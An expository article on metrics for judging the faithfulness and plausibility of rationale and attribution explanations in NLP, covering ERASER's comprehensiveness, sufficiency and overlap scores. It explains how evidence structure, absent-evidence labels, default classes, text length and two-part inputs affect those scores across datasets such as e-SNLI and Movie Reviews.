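# Faithfulness and plausibility metrics for explanations across NLP tasks beyond natural language inference

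## Removal tests, overlap scores and why inference datasets became a usual test case

A language model that labels a film review as positive does not normally give a reason for the label. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have built many methods that supply one afterwards, and a large family of these methods identifies the parts of the input that led to the label, such as the words "great" and "loved". A *rationale* is a subset of the input offered as the reason for an output, and can consist of words, phrases or whole sentences. An *attribution* gives every unit of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Keeping only the k highest-scoring units turns an attribution into a rationale. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe this top-k rule as the most common way to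 make the conversion.

Researchers judge such explanations with two kinds of score, which measure different properties. In a removal test, they delete either the rationale or everything else and record how the model's output changes. For an overlap score, they compare the rationale with the words people highlighted when asked to justify the same label.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the distinction its usual wording. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. (NLP researchers also use "faithfulness" for whether a summary agrees with its source document, which is a separate matter.)

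An explanation can be faithful or plausible without being both. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives two extreme examples. One is a printout of all the model's weights, which would be perfectly faithful but impossible for anyone to understand. The other is a list of the words people say they would rely on themselves, presented as an explanation of the model. This would be entirely plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

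Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. They therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also argue against using correct labels in these tests, because a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

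An implausible explanation may reflect a problem with either the attribution method or the model. If a method gives its top scores to "a" and "movie" in a glowing review, it may have misdescribed a sensible model or correctly described one that relies on uninformative words, as Lyu and colleagues point out. Overlap with human highlights cannot distinguish these cases, and some direct evidence suggests that it does not track faithfulness at all. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared overlap and faithfulness on an inference dataset for three language models and found absolute correlations below 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not one above about 0.14.

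### Where the importance scores come from

Four families of attribution method come up often. They all work on tokens, the words or word fragments that a model splits its input into.

*Attention* weights set how much each position draws on every other position. The simplest explanation treats large weights as a sign of importance, but each position already carries information from the rest of the sentence by the time the model applies the weights. *Gradient* methods compute how quickly the output would change if a token's numerical representation changed slightly. Variants multiply the gradient by the input, or average it along a path from a neutral baseline.

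*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME samples many altered versions of one input, collects the model's predictions on them and fits a sparse linear model whose large coefficients mark the important features (*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, 2019). SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. A token's score is its average effect on the prediction when it is added to the possible combinations of the other tokens, which requires deciding what it means for a token to be absent.

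Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Users therefore need a way to choose between methods, usually a removal test.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The idea behind removal tests is older than the standard formulas. If an explanation marks certain words as the important ones, erasing them ought to change the prediction, and erasing the least important words ought not to. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this into two measures, building on earlier work, and released them with a benchmark of seven datasets. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full input x, and r for the rationale. Then:

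comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so lower is better, although the name suggests the opposite. Both scores track the probability of the model's original answer, even if the model switches to another answer after the deletion. Both can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its original answer without the rationale.

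For an attribution, someone has to choose how many tokens count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to take as many tokens as people highlight on average in that dataset. The other is to try several cut-offs and average, which gives the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC. They use the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. With r<sub>k</sub> for the tokens up to the k-th cut-off, the comprehensiveness version is:

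AOPC = (1/6) × Σ [m(x) − m(x without r<sub>k</sub>)], for k = 0 to 5

The sum is divided by six because it includes a starting point, k = 0, where nothing has been removed and the difference is zero. The sufficiency version works the same way, with m(r<sub>k</sub>) as the second term of the difference.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This makes sense, since words that suffice for a prediction may not be the only ones that would. DeYoung and colleagues called the measurement of faithfulness an open question and presented their formulas as a starting point. The formulas have remained in use nonetheless. Basu and Chakraborty call them standard, and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies the effects of cutting attention layers out of large models, applies both measures to LIME and SHAP explanations. Because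 it uses cut-offs of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, its averages are not the same quantity as ERASER's.

### Overlap with human highlights

The ERASER benchmark has three measures of plausibility. *Token F1* treats each token as a separate yes-or-no decision. Precision is the share of the explanation's tokens that people also highlighted, recall is the share of the tokens people highlighted that the explanation also includes, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

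*IOU F1* compares spans, or unbroken runs of tokens. IOU (intersection over union), a measure from computer vision, is the number of tokens two spans share divided by the number in either span. A predicted span counts as a match if its IOU with some human span exceeds 0.5, and F1 is calculated from these matches. Unlike under exact matching, a predicted span can still match if it differs from the human span by a word at the edge.

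*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, needs no fixed cut-off. It summarises precision and recall as the threshold moves down the full ranking of tokens by importance. An attribution scores well if the highlighted tokens rank near the top.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a model receives the premise "A man in a long grey coat sits on a bench outside the station" and the hypothesis "The man waits for his sister". The model classifies whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. It predicts "open" with confidence 0.95. An attribution method ranks "waits", "for" and "man" highest, and these three words become the rationale.

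Without "man waits for", the hypothesis reads "The his sister", and confidence in the original answer falls to 0.30. Comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. With only "man waits for", confidence is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Both are good scores, but some of the 0.65 may be due to the broken sentence, since "The his sister" is out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the model's training data).

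The pair has 20 words, so the five AOPC cut-offs correspond to 0, 1, 2, 4 and 10 words if the software rounds down. If confidence falls by 0, 0.20, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.75 at these cut-offs, the AOPC is 2.10 / 6 = 0.35. A plain average would be 2.10 / 5 = 0.42. The difference is large enough that anyone comparing figures from two papers should check the divisor.

People highlighted four words, "waits for his sister". The explanation includes two of them, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and token F1 is 0.57. The two spans cover five different words, so the IOU is 2/5 = 0.40. This is below the threshold for a match, so IOU F1 for this example is zero. If "his" and "sister" come next in the attribution's ranking, AUPRC is just under 0.9. The same explanation thus looks poor, middling or very good depending on the overlap score.

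The low sufficiency score also means that the model hardly needed the first sentence, even though the question was about the relation between the two. Real models do this too. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier finding that a model given only the hypothesis picks the right label 67% of the time, while guessing among three equally common labels would succeed a third of the time. This is possible because certain words appear more often under certain labels. An explanation that exposed such a shortcut would be faithful, but people would find it odd.

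### Seven datasets, and the one that spread

Nothing in the formulas is specific to inference. DeYoung and colleagues proposed them for seven datasets at once, with inputs from a sentence to a full medical article:

| Dataset | What the model decides | Labels | Mean tokens per document | Share highlighted by people (training data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | whether a trial article reports that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 3 | 4,761 | 1.3% |
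| BoolQ | yes or no to a question about a Wikipedia article | 2 | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative review | 2 | 774 | 9.4% |
| FEVER | whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 2 | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer about a passage is true | 2 | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | which of five answers fits a common-sense question | 5 | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis | 3 | 16 | 27.3% |

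The figure of 16 for e-SNLI understates the length of a whole pair because the benchmark stores premise and hypothesis as separate documents. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) counted an average of 14.1 tokens for the premise and 8.3 for the hypothesis, about 22 together.

Later work has relied heavily on the dataset in that last row, e-SNLI. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) calls it a reference dataset for inference, and *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) includes it among three popular datasets for testing the prose explanations that large language models write. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built it into the toolkit for comparing attribution methods that they released in *EvalxNLP*, along with one dataset of film reviews and one of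 hate speech.

The way the data was collected shows why inference datasets are attractive as a test case. In natural language inference, the task in the invented example, a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must choose *entailment* (the premise makes the hypothesis true), *contradiction* (it makes it false) or *neutral* (neither). Bowman and colleagues took photo captions as premises and asked crowdworkers to write one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. This produced 570,000 short pairs, evenly divided among the labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people independently chose a label, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of those cases.

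Camburu and colleagues then had workers highlight the words that they considered essential to the label and write a sentence of explanation using them. They collected one set of highlights for each training pair and three for each pair in the validation and test data, so a researcher can compare a model's rationale with several people's choices and can also see how far those people differ. The rules depended on the label:

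- For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

The instructions also discouraged workers from highlighting words that the two sentences share. A model may well use these words, because they help show that both sentences describe the same scene. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* gives this as a reason why the highlights are sometimes unconvincing.

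The neutral pairs have a deeper problem. In *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of datasets with human explanations, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) argue that highlighting cannot justify a neutral label at all, and that the highlights were only a step towards the written explanation, which can. They also dispute ERASER's description of the e-SNLI highlights as more or less complete, since Camburu and colleagues accepted explanations of neutral and contradictory pairs that mentioned a single relevant element. The published instructions support Wiegreffe and Marasović on this point. Inference data are convenient, but their highlights partly reflect the annotation rules, so a model that finds a second valid piece of evidence can lose precision for it.

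### What other tasks lack

Texts in other tasks can be much longer than inference pairs, so removing the same percentage of tokens can be a very different intervention. The top 1% of a 20-word pair is less than one word, while the top 1% of an average article in Evidence Inference is about 48 tokens, more than two such pairs. Length also kept DeYoung and colleagues from running BERT, then the standard language model for such tasks, on their two longest datasets, so they used an older kind of network instead.

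Long documents are also expensive to highlight fully. DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark *all* the evidence in 200 film reviews, 199 BoolQ passages and 125 medical articles. A review took an average of 5 minutes, a passage 21 and an article 31, at a cost of about $13 per article. In the validation data for film reviews, the highlighted share of the text was 7.5% under the original annotation and 19.1% in the subset with exhaustive annotation. A reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so repeatedly, and the original annotators did not need to mark every instance.

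Free-text output poses a different problem. All seven ERASER tasks have between two and five possible answers, so researchers can compare m(x), a single probability, before and after a deletion. A summary or a paragraph of advice has no such number, and after a deletion the model may express the same meaning in different words, so researchers have to decide what counts as a change. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) prompts the model again with only the selected sentences, or with those sentences missing, and uses a separate inference model to check whether the new text entails the original output sentence. Its scores in effect measure how much of the original output survives, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, the reverse of ERASER on both measures. The test can also miss the importance of a deleted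 sentence because a large model can produce plausible text from memory without it, a problem that would rarely arise with a small classifier.

Many tasks have no datasets with human highlights. Wiegreffe and Marasović's review lists two dozen highlight datasets. The largest, e-SNLI, has about 569,000 pairs, four times as many as the next largest. Nearly all the others concern classification or question answering; one covers machine translation, and none covers summarisation or language modelling. Some labels also cannot be explained by highlighting. For example, a comment is judged free of personal attacks because it contains none, so the annotator has nothing to highlight.

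Token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC cannot be computed without human highlights. Removal tests can still be run, since they need only the model and its input, but one of ERASER's two versions of these tests sets the size of the rationale to the average length of the human highlights. On a task without highlights, the researcher must choose that size on other grounds or average over several cut-offs.

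## Which properties of a task make removal tests informative

Researchers can compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency for any classifier, but the same score can mean different things on different tasks. A comprehensiveness of 0.1 may come from a bad explanation, or from a good explanation of a review that makes the same complaint six times. Anyone extending these measures to a new task should therefore describe how evidence is distributed in its inputs before choosing a metric, as part of justifying that choice. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful, so it should be justified by how people will use the explanation.

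Five properties matter most: whether pieces of evidence repeat or depend on each other, whether any label is based on something being absent, which label the model predicts when it has no evidence, how long the text is and how much of it is evidence, and whether the input has two parts.

### Redundant and dependent evidence

Evidence is *redundant* when several parts of the input each support the output alone, and *dependent* when they support it only together. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give an example of redundancy in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*: "The movie is great. I really liked it." Either sentence is enough to show that the review is positive. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) give an example of dependence in *SPEX*: masking "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress" turns the model's score from positive to negative.

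Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show what this does to the scores, using two models simple enough to work out by hand. Each has four features, which equal 1 when present and 0 when removed:

f<sub>3</sub> = 0.7 × (x<sub>1</sub> or x<sub>2</sub>) + 0.3 × (x<sub>3</sub> or x<sub>4</sub>)

f<sub>4</sub> = 0.7 × (x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>) + 0.3 × (x<sub>3</sub> and x<sub>4</sub>)

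Both models output 1 when all four features are present. The evidence in f<sub>3</sub> is redundant because either feature in a pair is enough to produce that pair's share of the output, while the evidence in f<sub>4</sub> is dependent because both features are needed.

Edin and colleagues remove the features one at a time, measure how far the output is below 1 after each removal, and average the four results. For comprehensiveness, they remove the most important feature first, so the best possible score is the highest average any order can produce. For sufficiency, they remove the least important feature first, so the best possible score is the lowest average. Unlike ERASER's formula, theirs does not include a step before any feature is removed.

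| Model | Score | Order of removal | Fall after each removal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f<sub>3</sub> ("or") | best comprehensiveness | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>4</sub> | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1 | 2.4 / 4 = 0.60 |
| f<sub>4</sub> ("and") | best comprehensiveness | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>4</sub> | 0.7, 1, 1, 1 | 3.7 / 4 = 0.925 |
| f<sub>3</sub> ("or") | best sufficiency | x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>4</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> | 0, 0, 0.3, 1 | 1.3 / 4 = 0.325 |
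| f<sub>4</sub> ("and") | best sufficiency | x<sub>3</sub>, x<sub>4</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> | 0.3, 0.3, 1, 1 | 2.6 / 4 = 0.65 |

In the "or" model, the first removal never has any effect, because the other member of the pair is still there. The fastest way to lower the output is to remove both members of the pair that contributes more to it. In the "and" model, removing x<sub>1</sub> eliminates the first pair's contribution and removing x<sub>3</sub> eliminates the second's, so the output reaches zero after two removals.

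For sufficiency, the aim is to keep the output high for as long as possible. The "or" model's output stays the same when one member of each pair is removed. The "and" model's output falls at the first removal, whichever member goes first, so it is best to start with the pair whose removal lowers the output least.

A perfect explanation therefore scores 0.60 for comprehensiveness on one model and 0.925 on the other. Its sufficiency scores, for which lower is better, are 0.325 and 0.65 respectively. Redundancy makes comprehensiveness look worse and sufficiency look better, and dependence does the reverse. The table also implies that no single ranking can earn both best scores, even for one model. For f<sub>3</sub>, the best comprehensiveness score requires ranking x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> at the top, while the best sufficiency score requires ranking one feature from each pair at the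 top.

The structure of the evidence also determines which measure can distinguish a complete explanation from a partial one. In the "or" model, keeping x<sub>1</sub> alone preserves as much of the output as keeping both x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, so sufficiency is the same whether or not the explanation includes all the evidence. Comprehensiveness has the same limitation in the "and" model, where removing x<sub>1</sub> alone changes the output as much as removing both, so an explanation that includes only half of the necessary evidence scores the same as a complete one.

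Real models combine features in more complicated ways. Edin and colleagues searched for the best possible order in which to remove features on several datasets. Keeping five candidate orders at each step was enough for every dataset except AG-News, a text classification dataset, where they needed 1,000. They suspect that some features in AG-News have an effect only when several are removed together, but they did not verify this.

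### Redundancy in long documents

Redundancy is common in long documents and affects recent models. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long PDF files, where a sentence often restates a number from a chart. In their test sample from one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a second copy of a necessary fact outside the passage annotators had marked as evidence. In a larger pooled sample, the rate was 14 of 26 questions for financial reports but only 4% for tutorial slides.

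They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and covered up the marked passage. When another copy remained in the input, 76–94% of the answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every copy, only 20–53% did. For 41–56% of these answers, covering the marked passage alone would have wrongly suggested that the answer did not depend on the fact. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model. Three of the four models read images of pages, but the effect was at least as large for the one that read plain text.

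Yuan and colleagues distinguish three things people might want to learn from such a test. Covering one passage shows whether that passage is necessary, and covering every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows the third thing, which copy the model read, so neither can confirm that an explanation pointing to a particular copy is faithful.

Copies distort the attribution as well as the removal test. One attribution method split the credit among the copies, so the marked passage scored only about a third of what it scored as the sole source. Its average rank also fell from 2.7 to 13.0, low enough that a short top-k rationale could omit it.

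Scoring each passage only by what it adds to the rest does not help when passages repeat each other. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose such a score to stop repetition from inflating importance. By their derivation, two exact duplicates both receive zero in the ideal case, even if the answer depends entirely on their content.

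To deal with redundancy, Madsen and colleagues mask the top-ranked words, retrain the model, recompute the importance scores and mask the next group. In the example above, masking "great" leaves "I really liked it", and a faithful method should then rank "liked" highly, so that it is masked next. On a dataset of long medical records, gradient scores passed the test only with this recomputation. Across eight datasets, the methods that passed varied with both the task and the model.

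### Fidelity curves

A researcher with a new dataset needs a way to find out whether its evidence is redundant or dependent. In the founding study on this question, *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran removal tests on rationales highlighted by humans. They used six datasets and tested logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network) and RoBERTa (a language model closely related to BERT).

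People's highlights did not reliably score well. For five of the six datasets, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or random forests. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was between 0.3 and 0.5. A low score can mean that the annotators missed something. In one Wikipedia comment, they highlighted one personal attack but overlooked a second. RoBERTa was just as confident with only the highlighted words, and removing them lowered its confidence by 0.001.

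Carton and colleagues drew *fidelity curves* to learn more than they could from the two scores alone. They dropped a random 5% of the words in a rationale, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and recomputed both scores at every step, averaging over several random draws. Dropped words go back into the rest of the text, so each step affects both scores.

Suppose the rationale is the pair x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> from the models above, and we drop x<sub>1</sub> from it. In the "or" model, sufficiency stays good because x<sub>2</sub> alone still supports the output, but comprehensiveness falls sharply because x<sub>1</sub>, now in the rest of the input, supports it too. In the "and" model, neither word supports the output alone, so sufficiency gets much worse while comprehensiveness stays good. Carton and colleagues add that both scores decline quickly if every word matters individually, and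 slowly if the rationale is full of irrelevant words.

| Reading | Sufficiency worsens | Comprehensiveness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | quickly | quickly |
| Redundancy | slowly | quickly |
| Irrelevance | slowly | slowly |
| Dependence | quickly | slowly |

With RoBERTa, the six datasets gave these results:

| Dataset | What the model decides | Mean words | Share highlighted | Highlights meant to be complete? | Reading |
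|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | whether a comment contains a personal attack | 52 | 19.1% | yes | redundancy |
| SST | whether a snippet from a film review is positive | 19 | 34.6% | yes | redundancy |
| Movie Reviews | whether a full review is positive | 774 | 11.3% | no | redundancy |
| MultiRC | whether an answer about a passage is true | 322 | 22.9% | yes | dependence |
| FEVER | whether a text supports a claim | 321 | 24.0% | no | brevity |
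| e-SNLI | how a hypothesis relates to a premise | 21 | 25.2% | yes | dependence |

All three tasks with a single text showed redundancy. The three tasks that combine a document with a query showed less redundancy and more dependence, although FEVER is a doubtful case. Both of its curves fell quickly. Carton and colleagues describe this as irrelevance in their discussion, but it counts as brevity in their table of readings. They suggest that FEVER differs from MultiRC because its highlights are one continuous stretch of text, while MultiRC's are several sentences that people need to combine.

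That explanation concerns how the data was made as much as the task itself, and Carton and colleagues warn that six datasets are too few to separate the two. The SST highlights, for example, come from an algorithm that collects every strongly positive or negative phrase in a snippet, which could produce redundancy by itself. Individual examples can also go against the pattern, such as "never fails", which is dependent evidence in a sentiment task. The curves are therefore more useful for checking a new dataset than for generalizing about types of task.

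Query tasks have an obvious reason to show more dependence, since the model has to relate one text to another. Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023), in *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, point out that fact-checking, reading comprehension and natural language inference all require reasoning over spans in different parts of the input, while most highlights mark only individual words or adjacent ones. Dependence can also extend over long distances. Kang and colleagues describe a question with 128 sentences of context, where answering it requires three of them. Their method, which scores combinations of inputs, identified those three sentences as the most important combination of that size.

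### Labels that rest on an absence

WikiAttack is the clearest case of a label that depends on something being absent, since a comment is a non-attack only if it contains no attack. Annotators highlighted about 35% of the words in comments with an attack and less than 5% in comments without one, where the intended rationale is empty.

Removal tests give odd results for an empty rationale. Removing it leaves the text unchanged, so comprehensiveness is exactly zero. Keeping only the rationale leaves an empty input, so sufficiency measures how the model responds to no text. Carton and colleagues give the example of a polite comment that ends "have a good one". Its sufficiency on ERASER's scale is 0.029, which is nearly perfect, but only because the model also predicts "no attack" when given no text.

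Attribution methods that use a top-k rule always return k words. For a harmless comment, they select harmless words, and deleting these will probably change the model's prediction little, so low comprehensiveness doesn't show that the method has failed.

*What is Missing?* (2026), a study of image models, points out that if a model assigns a class because a concept is absent, images of that class will typically not contain the concept, so the usual attributions cannot show it. The paper proposes computing the attribution for that class on images where the concept is present. For WikiAttack, this would mean explaining the "no attack" score on comments that contain insults, where the insults should receive negative attributions. However, attributions are noisy, and a negative one is not enough to prove that the model relies on an absence.

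Some labels depend only partly on missing information. In e-SNLI, a pair is often neutral because the premise fails to mention something, and people highlighted 16% of the words for neutral pairs, compared with close to 40% for entailment. Yet comprehensiveness was fairly even across the three labels. Unequal highlighting is a reason to report scores separately for each label, though the scores may not differ.

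### The model's default class

A classifier has to give an answer even to an empty input, and it often favours one label. Suppose a fact-checking model gives "supports" a probability of 0.80 and "refutes" 0.20 when it sees no text. If the model labels a claim "supports" with confidence 0.95, deleting the entire text lowers that confidence by only 0.15. For a claim it labels "refutes" with the same confidence, the drop is 0.75.

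Carton and colleagues call this drop the *null difference*. It is a rough upper limit on comprehensiveness, since deleting some of the words should seldom cause a larger drop than deleting them all. It is also roughly the worst possible sufficiency score. In this invented example, even a faithful explanation of a "supports" label can hardly score above 0.15 for comprehensiveness, and even a poor one can hardly score worse than 0.15 for sufficiency, so both measures have little room to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

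On FEVER, too, removing the highlighted evidence affected "refutes" more than "supports", but the difference evened out once Carton and colleagues rescaled the scores by the null difference. On Movie Reviews and MultiRC, comprehensiveness remained higher for negative reviews and false answers after the same correction, so a default class is not always the cause of such differences.

The only safe way to find a model's default label is to run the trained model on an empty input. Counting the labels in the training data will not reliably reveal it. The three labels in e-SNLI are equally common, but the RoBERTa model developed a strong bias towards "neutral".

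### How much of the text is evidence

The scores also depend on how many features carry the evidence, even when the features do not interact. Edin and colleagues show this with two models that add up weighted features. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. When all the features are present, these weights are the correct attributions, so both explanations are perfect. But the first model has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 and a sufficiency of 0.50, while the second has 0.90 and 0.35. The second model does better on both measures because most of its output comes from one feature.

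Length has another effect when researchers remove every word in turn and average the results. Suppose one word determines the output and they remove the other words first. In a text of 10 words, the first nine steps contribute zero, so sufficiency is 0.10. In a text of 100 words, it is 0.01, not because the explanation is better but because the average includes more steps that have no effect. Edin and colleagues suspect that this kind of dilution pushes scores on long texts towards their best values.

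One alternative is to remove only a few of the top-ranked words, but this requires choosing how many. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes one to five tokens for datasets with short contexts and 1–5% of tokens for datasets with long contexts, partly to avoid leaving the model with almost no text. This is sensible within each dataset, but scores from the two groups are not directly comparable.

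The share and form of the evidence also affect how natural the remaining text is. Keeping only the highlights leaves about 82 words of an average film review but only five of an average e-SNLI pair. In FEVER and MultiRC, annotators highlighted whole sentences, so the remaining text is usually grammatical. A poor sufficiency score on e-SNLI is therefore more likely to reflect the model's poor handling of fragments. Carton and colleagues found some evidence for this. RoBERTa trained only on the highlighted words was significantly more accurate on highlighted e-SNLI text than RoBERTa trained on full text.

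### Inputs with two parts

Many tasks combine a passage with a question, claim or hypothesis, and researchers must decide whether a removal test may delete words from both. Removing the question will usually change a model's output, whatever the passage contains, because the input no longer specifies what to answer. The test will therefore rate the question as highly important, which is correct but doesn't show which part of the passage the model used.

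Deleting words only from the passage avoids this problem, but the model may not need the passage. If it hardly uses the passage, comprehensiveness for the passage cannot be high. Madsen and colleagues masked words in only one of the two sentences in SNLI, the inference dataset that e-SNLI builds on. They note that masking that whole sentence does not necessarily reduce a model to guessing, because the other sentence can contain clues to the label. A researcher who leaves the question intact should therefore also measure the model's confidence on the question alone, as a counterpart to the empty input.

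Sufficiency raises a more basic difficulty. In one e-SNLI pair that Carton and colleagues discuss, the premise describes a man who sits on a couch and the hypothesis has him "laying down". RoBERTa's confidence in its original answer fell by 0.999 without the highlighted words, "sits" and "laying", and by 0.998 with only those words. Carton and colleagues regard the rationale as truly sufficient and attribute the second drop to the model not having learned the rule. But two isolated verbs may not be an inference problem, since nothing indicates that they describe the same man.

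Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, develop the second view into a general argument. They accept sufficiency as a reasonable requirement when the task is to find information in a text, because part of the text can contain the whole answer. For tasks that need reasoning or common sense, they argue that a rationale is meant to complement the question. One of their examples asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and offers "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A model given this sentence and the three options without the question has to solve a different problem.

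To test the idea, two models were trained on human-written explanations. One saw only the explanation (plus the answer options for the common-sense questions), and the other also saw the original input.

| Dataset | Accuracy with explanation only | Accuracy with input and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.7% | 98.7% | 1.1 points |
| CoS-E, three options | 84.8% | 90.4% | 5.6 points |
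| CoS-E, five options | 68.6% | 80.8% | 12.2 points |

Each model was trained and tested on the same kind of input, so unfamiliar text cannot explain the gains. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the small gain on e-SNLI to its instructions, which told annotators to write self-contained explanations. The experiment used written explanations and separately trained models, so it does not directly measure what happens when highlighted words are fed back into the original model. Highlights may well do worse, because they cannot supply knowledge missing from the input.

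A sufficiency test can still be informative for question answering if the model receives the full question along with the rationale from the passage. The model is then still solving the original task, and the score reflects only what is missing from the passage. For natural language inference, it is less obvious which part to keep whole, because the evidence usually lies in both sentences.

### ERASER's results by dataset

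These properties help explain the original results on the ERASER benchmark. DeYoung and colleagues tested attention, gradients and LIME on all seven datasets, and scored random word rankings for comparison. LIME had the best comprehensiveness on all but one dataset.

| Dataset | Task score | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
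| e-SNLI | 0.960 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.389 | 0.487 |
| CoS-E | 0.487 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.213 | 0.029 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.970 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.028 | 0.000 | −0.154 | 0.005 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | 0.006 | −0.001 | −0.128 | −0.026 |

*The task score is accuracy for CoS-E and F1 for the others. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.*

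LIME's comprehensiveness is 0.437 on e-SNLI, against 0.081 for random order, and 0.187 on Movie Reviews, against 0.058. By this measure alone, LIME appears to explain inference models much better than sentiment models.

Sufficiency scores suggest the opposite. LIME beats random order by 0.237 on Movie Reviews, the widest margin in the table, but by only 0.098 on e-SNLI. The "or" and "and" models would predict this if reviews are redundant and inference pairs are dependent. A few good words are enough to identify a positive review, but deleting them leaves plenty of others. On e-SNLI, attention weights had a sufficiency score of 0.583, which is worse than random order.

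None of the three methods exceeds 0.03 for comprehensiveness on BoolQ, partly because the model itself was poor. Its F1 of 0.471 on yes-or-no questions is about what guessing would achieve, and a model that has not learned to find the answer has no evidence for an explanation to uncover. DeYoung and colleagues also note that the gaps between methods tend to be small where the model performs badly. Low task scores are not the whole explanation, because LIME clearly beat random order on CoS-E, where the model was right 49% of the time with five options.

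Architecture is another confound, since only the five datasets with shorter texts have a model that puts an LSTM on top of BERT. The two datasets with the lowest comprehensiveness also have the longest texts, the weakest models and a different architecture, so this table can't show how much of the difference comes from the task. The comparison between Movie Reviews and e-SNLI is more reliable because both models have the same architecture and an F1 of at least 0.96, but the datasets still differ greatly in text length and number of labels.

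### A form for describing a task

A researcher can record all of this on one page before running any explanation method. Most entries come from reading a few dozen examples, but the default class and the task score require the trained model. The form below covers two of the datasets, with lengths and shares from Carton and colleagues and task scores from DeYoung and colleagues.

| Question | Movie Reviews | e-SNLI |
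|---|---|---|
| Do pieces of evidence repeat, or work only together? | mostly repeat, with some joint phrases such as "never fails" | mostly work together, across the two sentences |
| Does any label rest on an absence? | no | partly: neutral |
| What does the model answer on an empty input, and how confidently? | measure for each model | measure for each model; RoBERTa favoured neutral |
| How long is the text, and how much of it is evidence? | 774 words, 11% | 21 words, 25% |
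| Does the input have parts, and which may the test delete from? | one part | two parts; deletions from both, with a separate score for the hypothesis alone |
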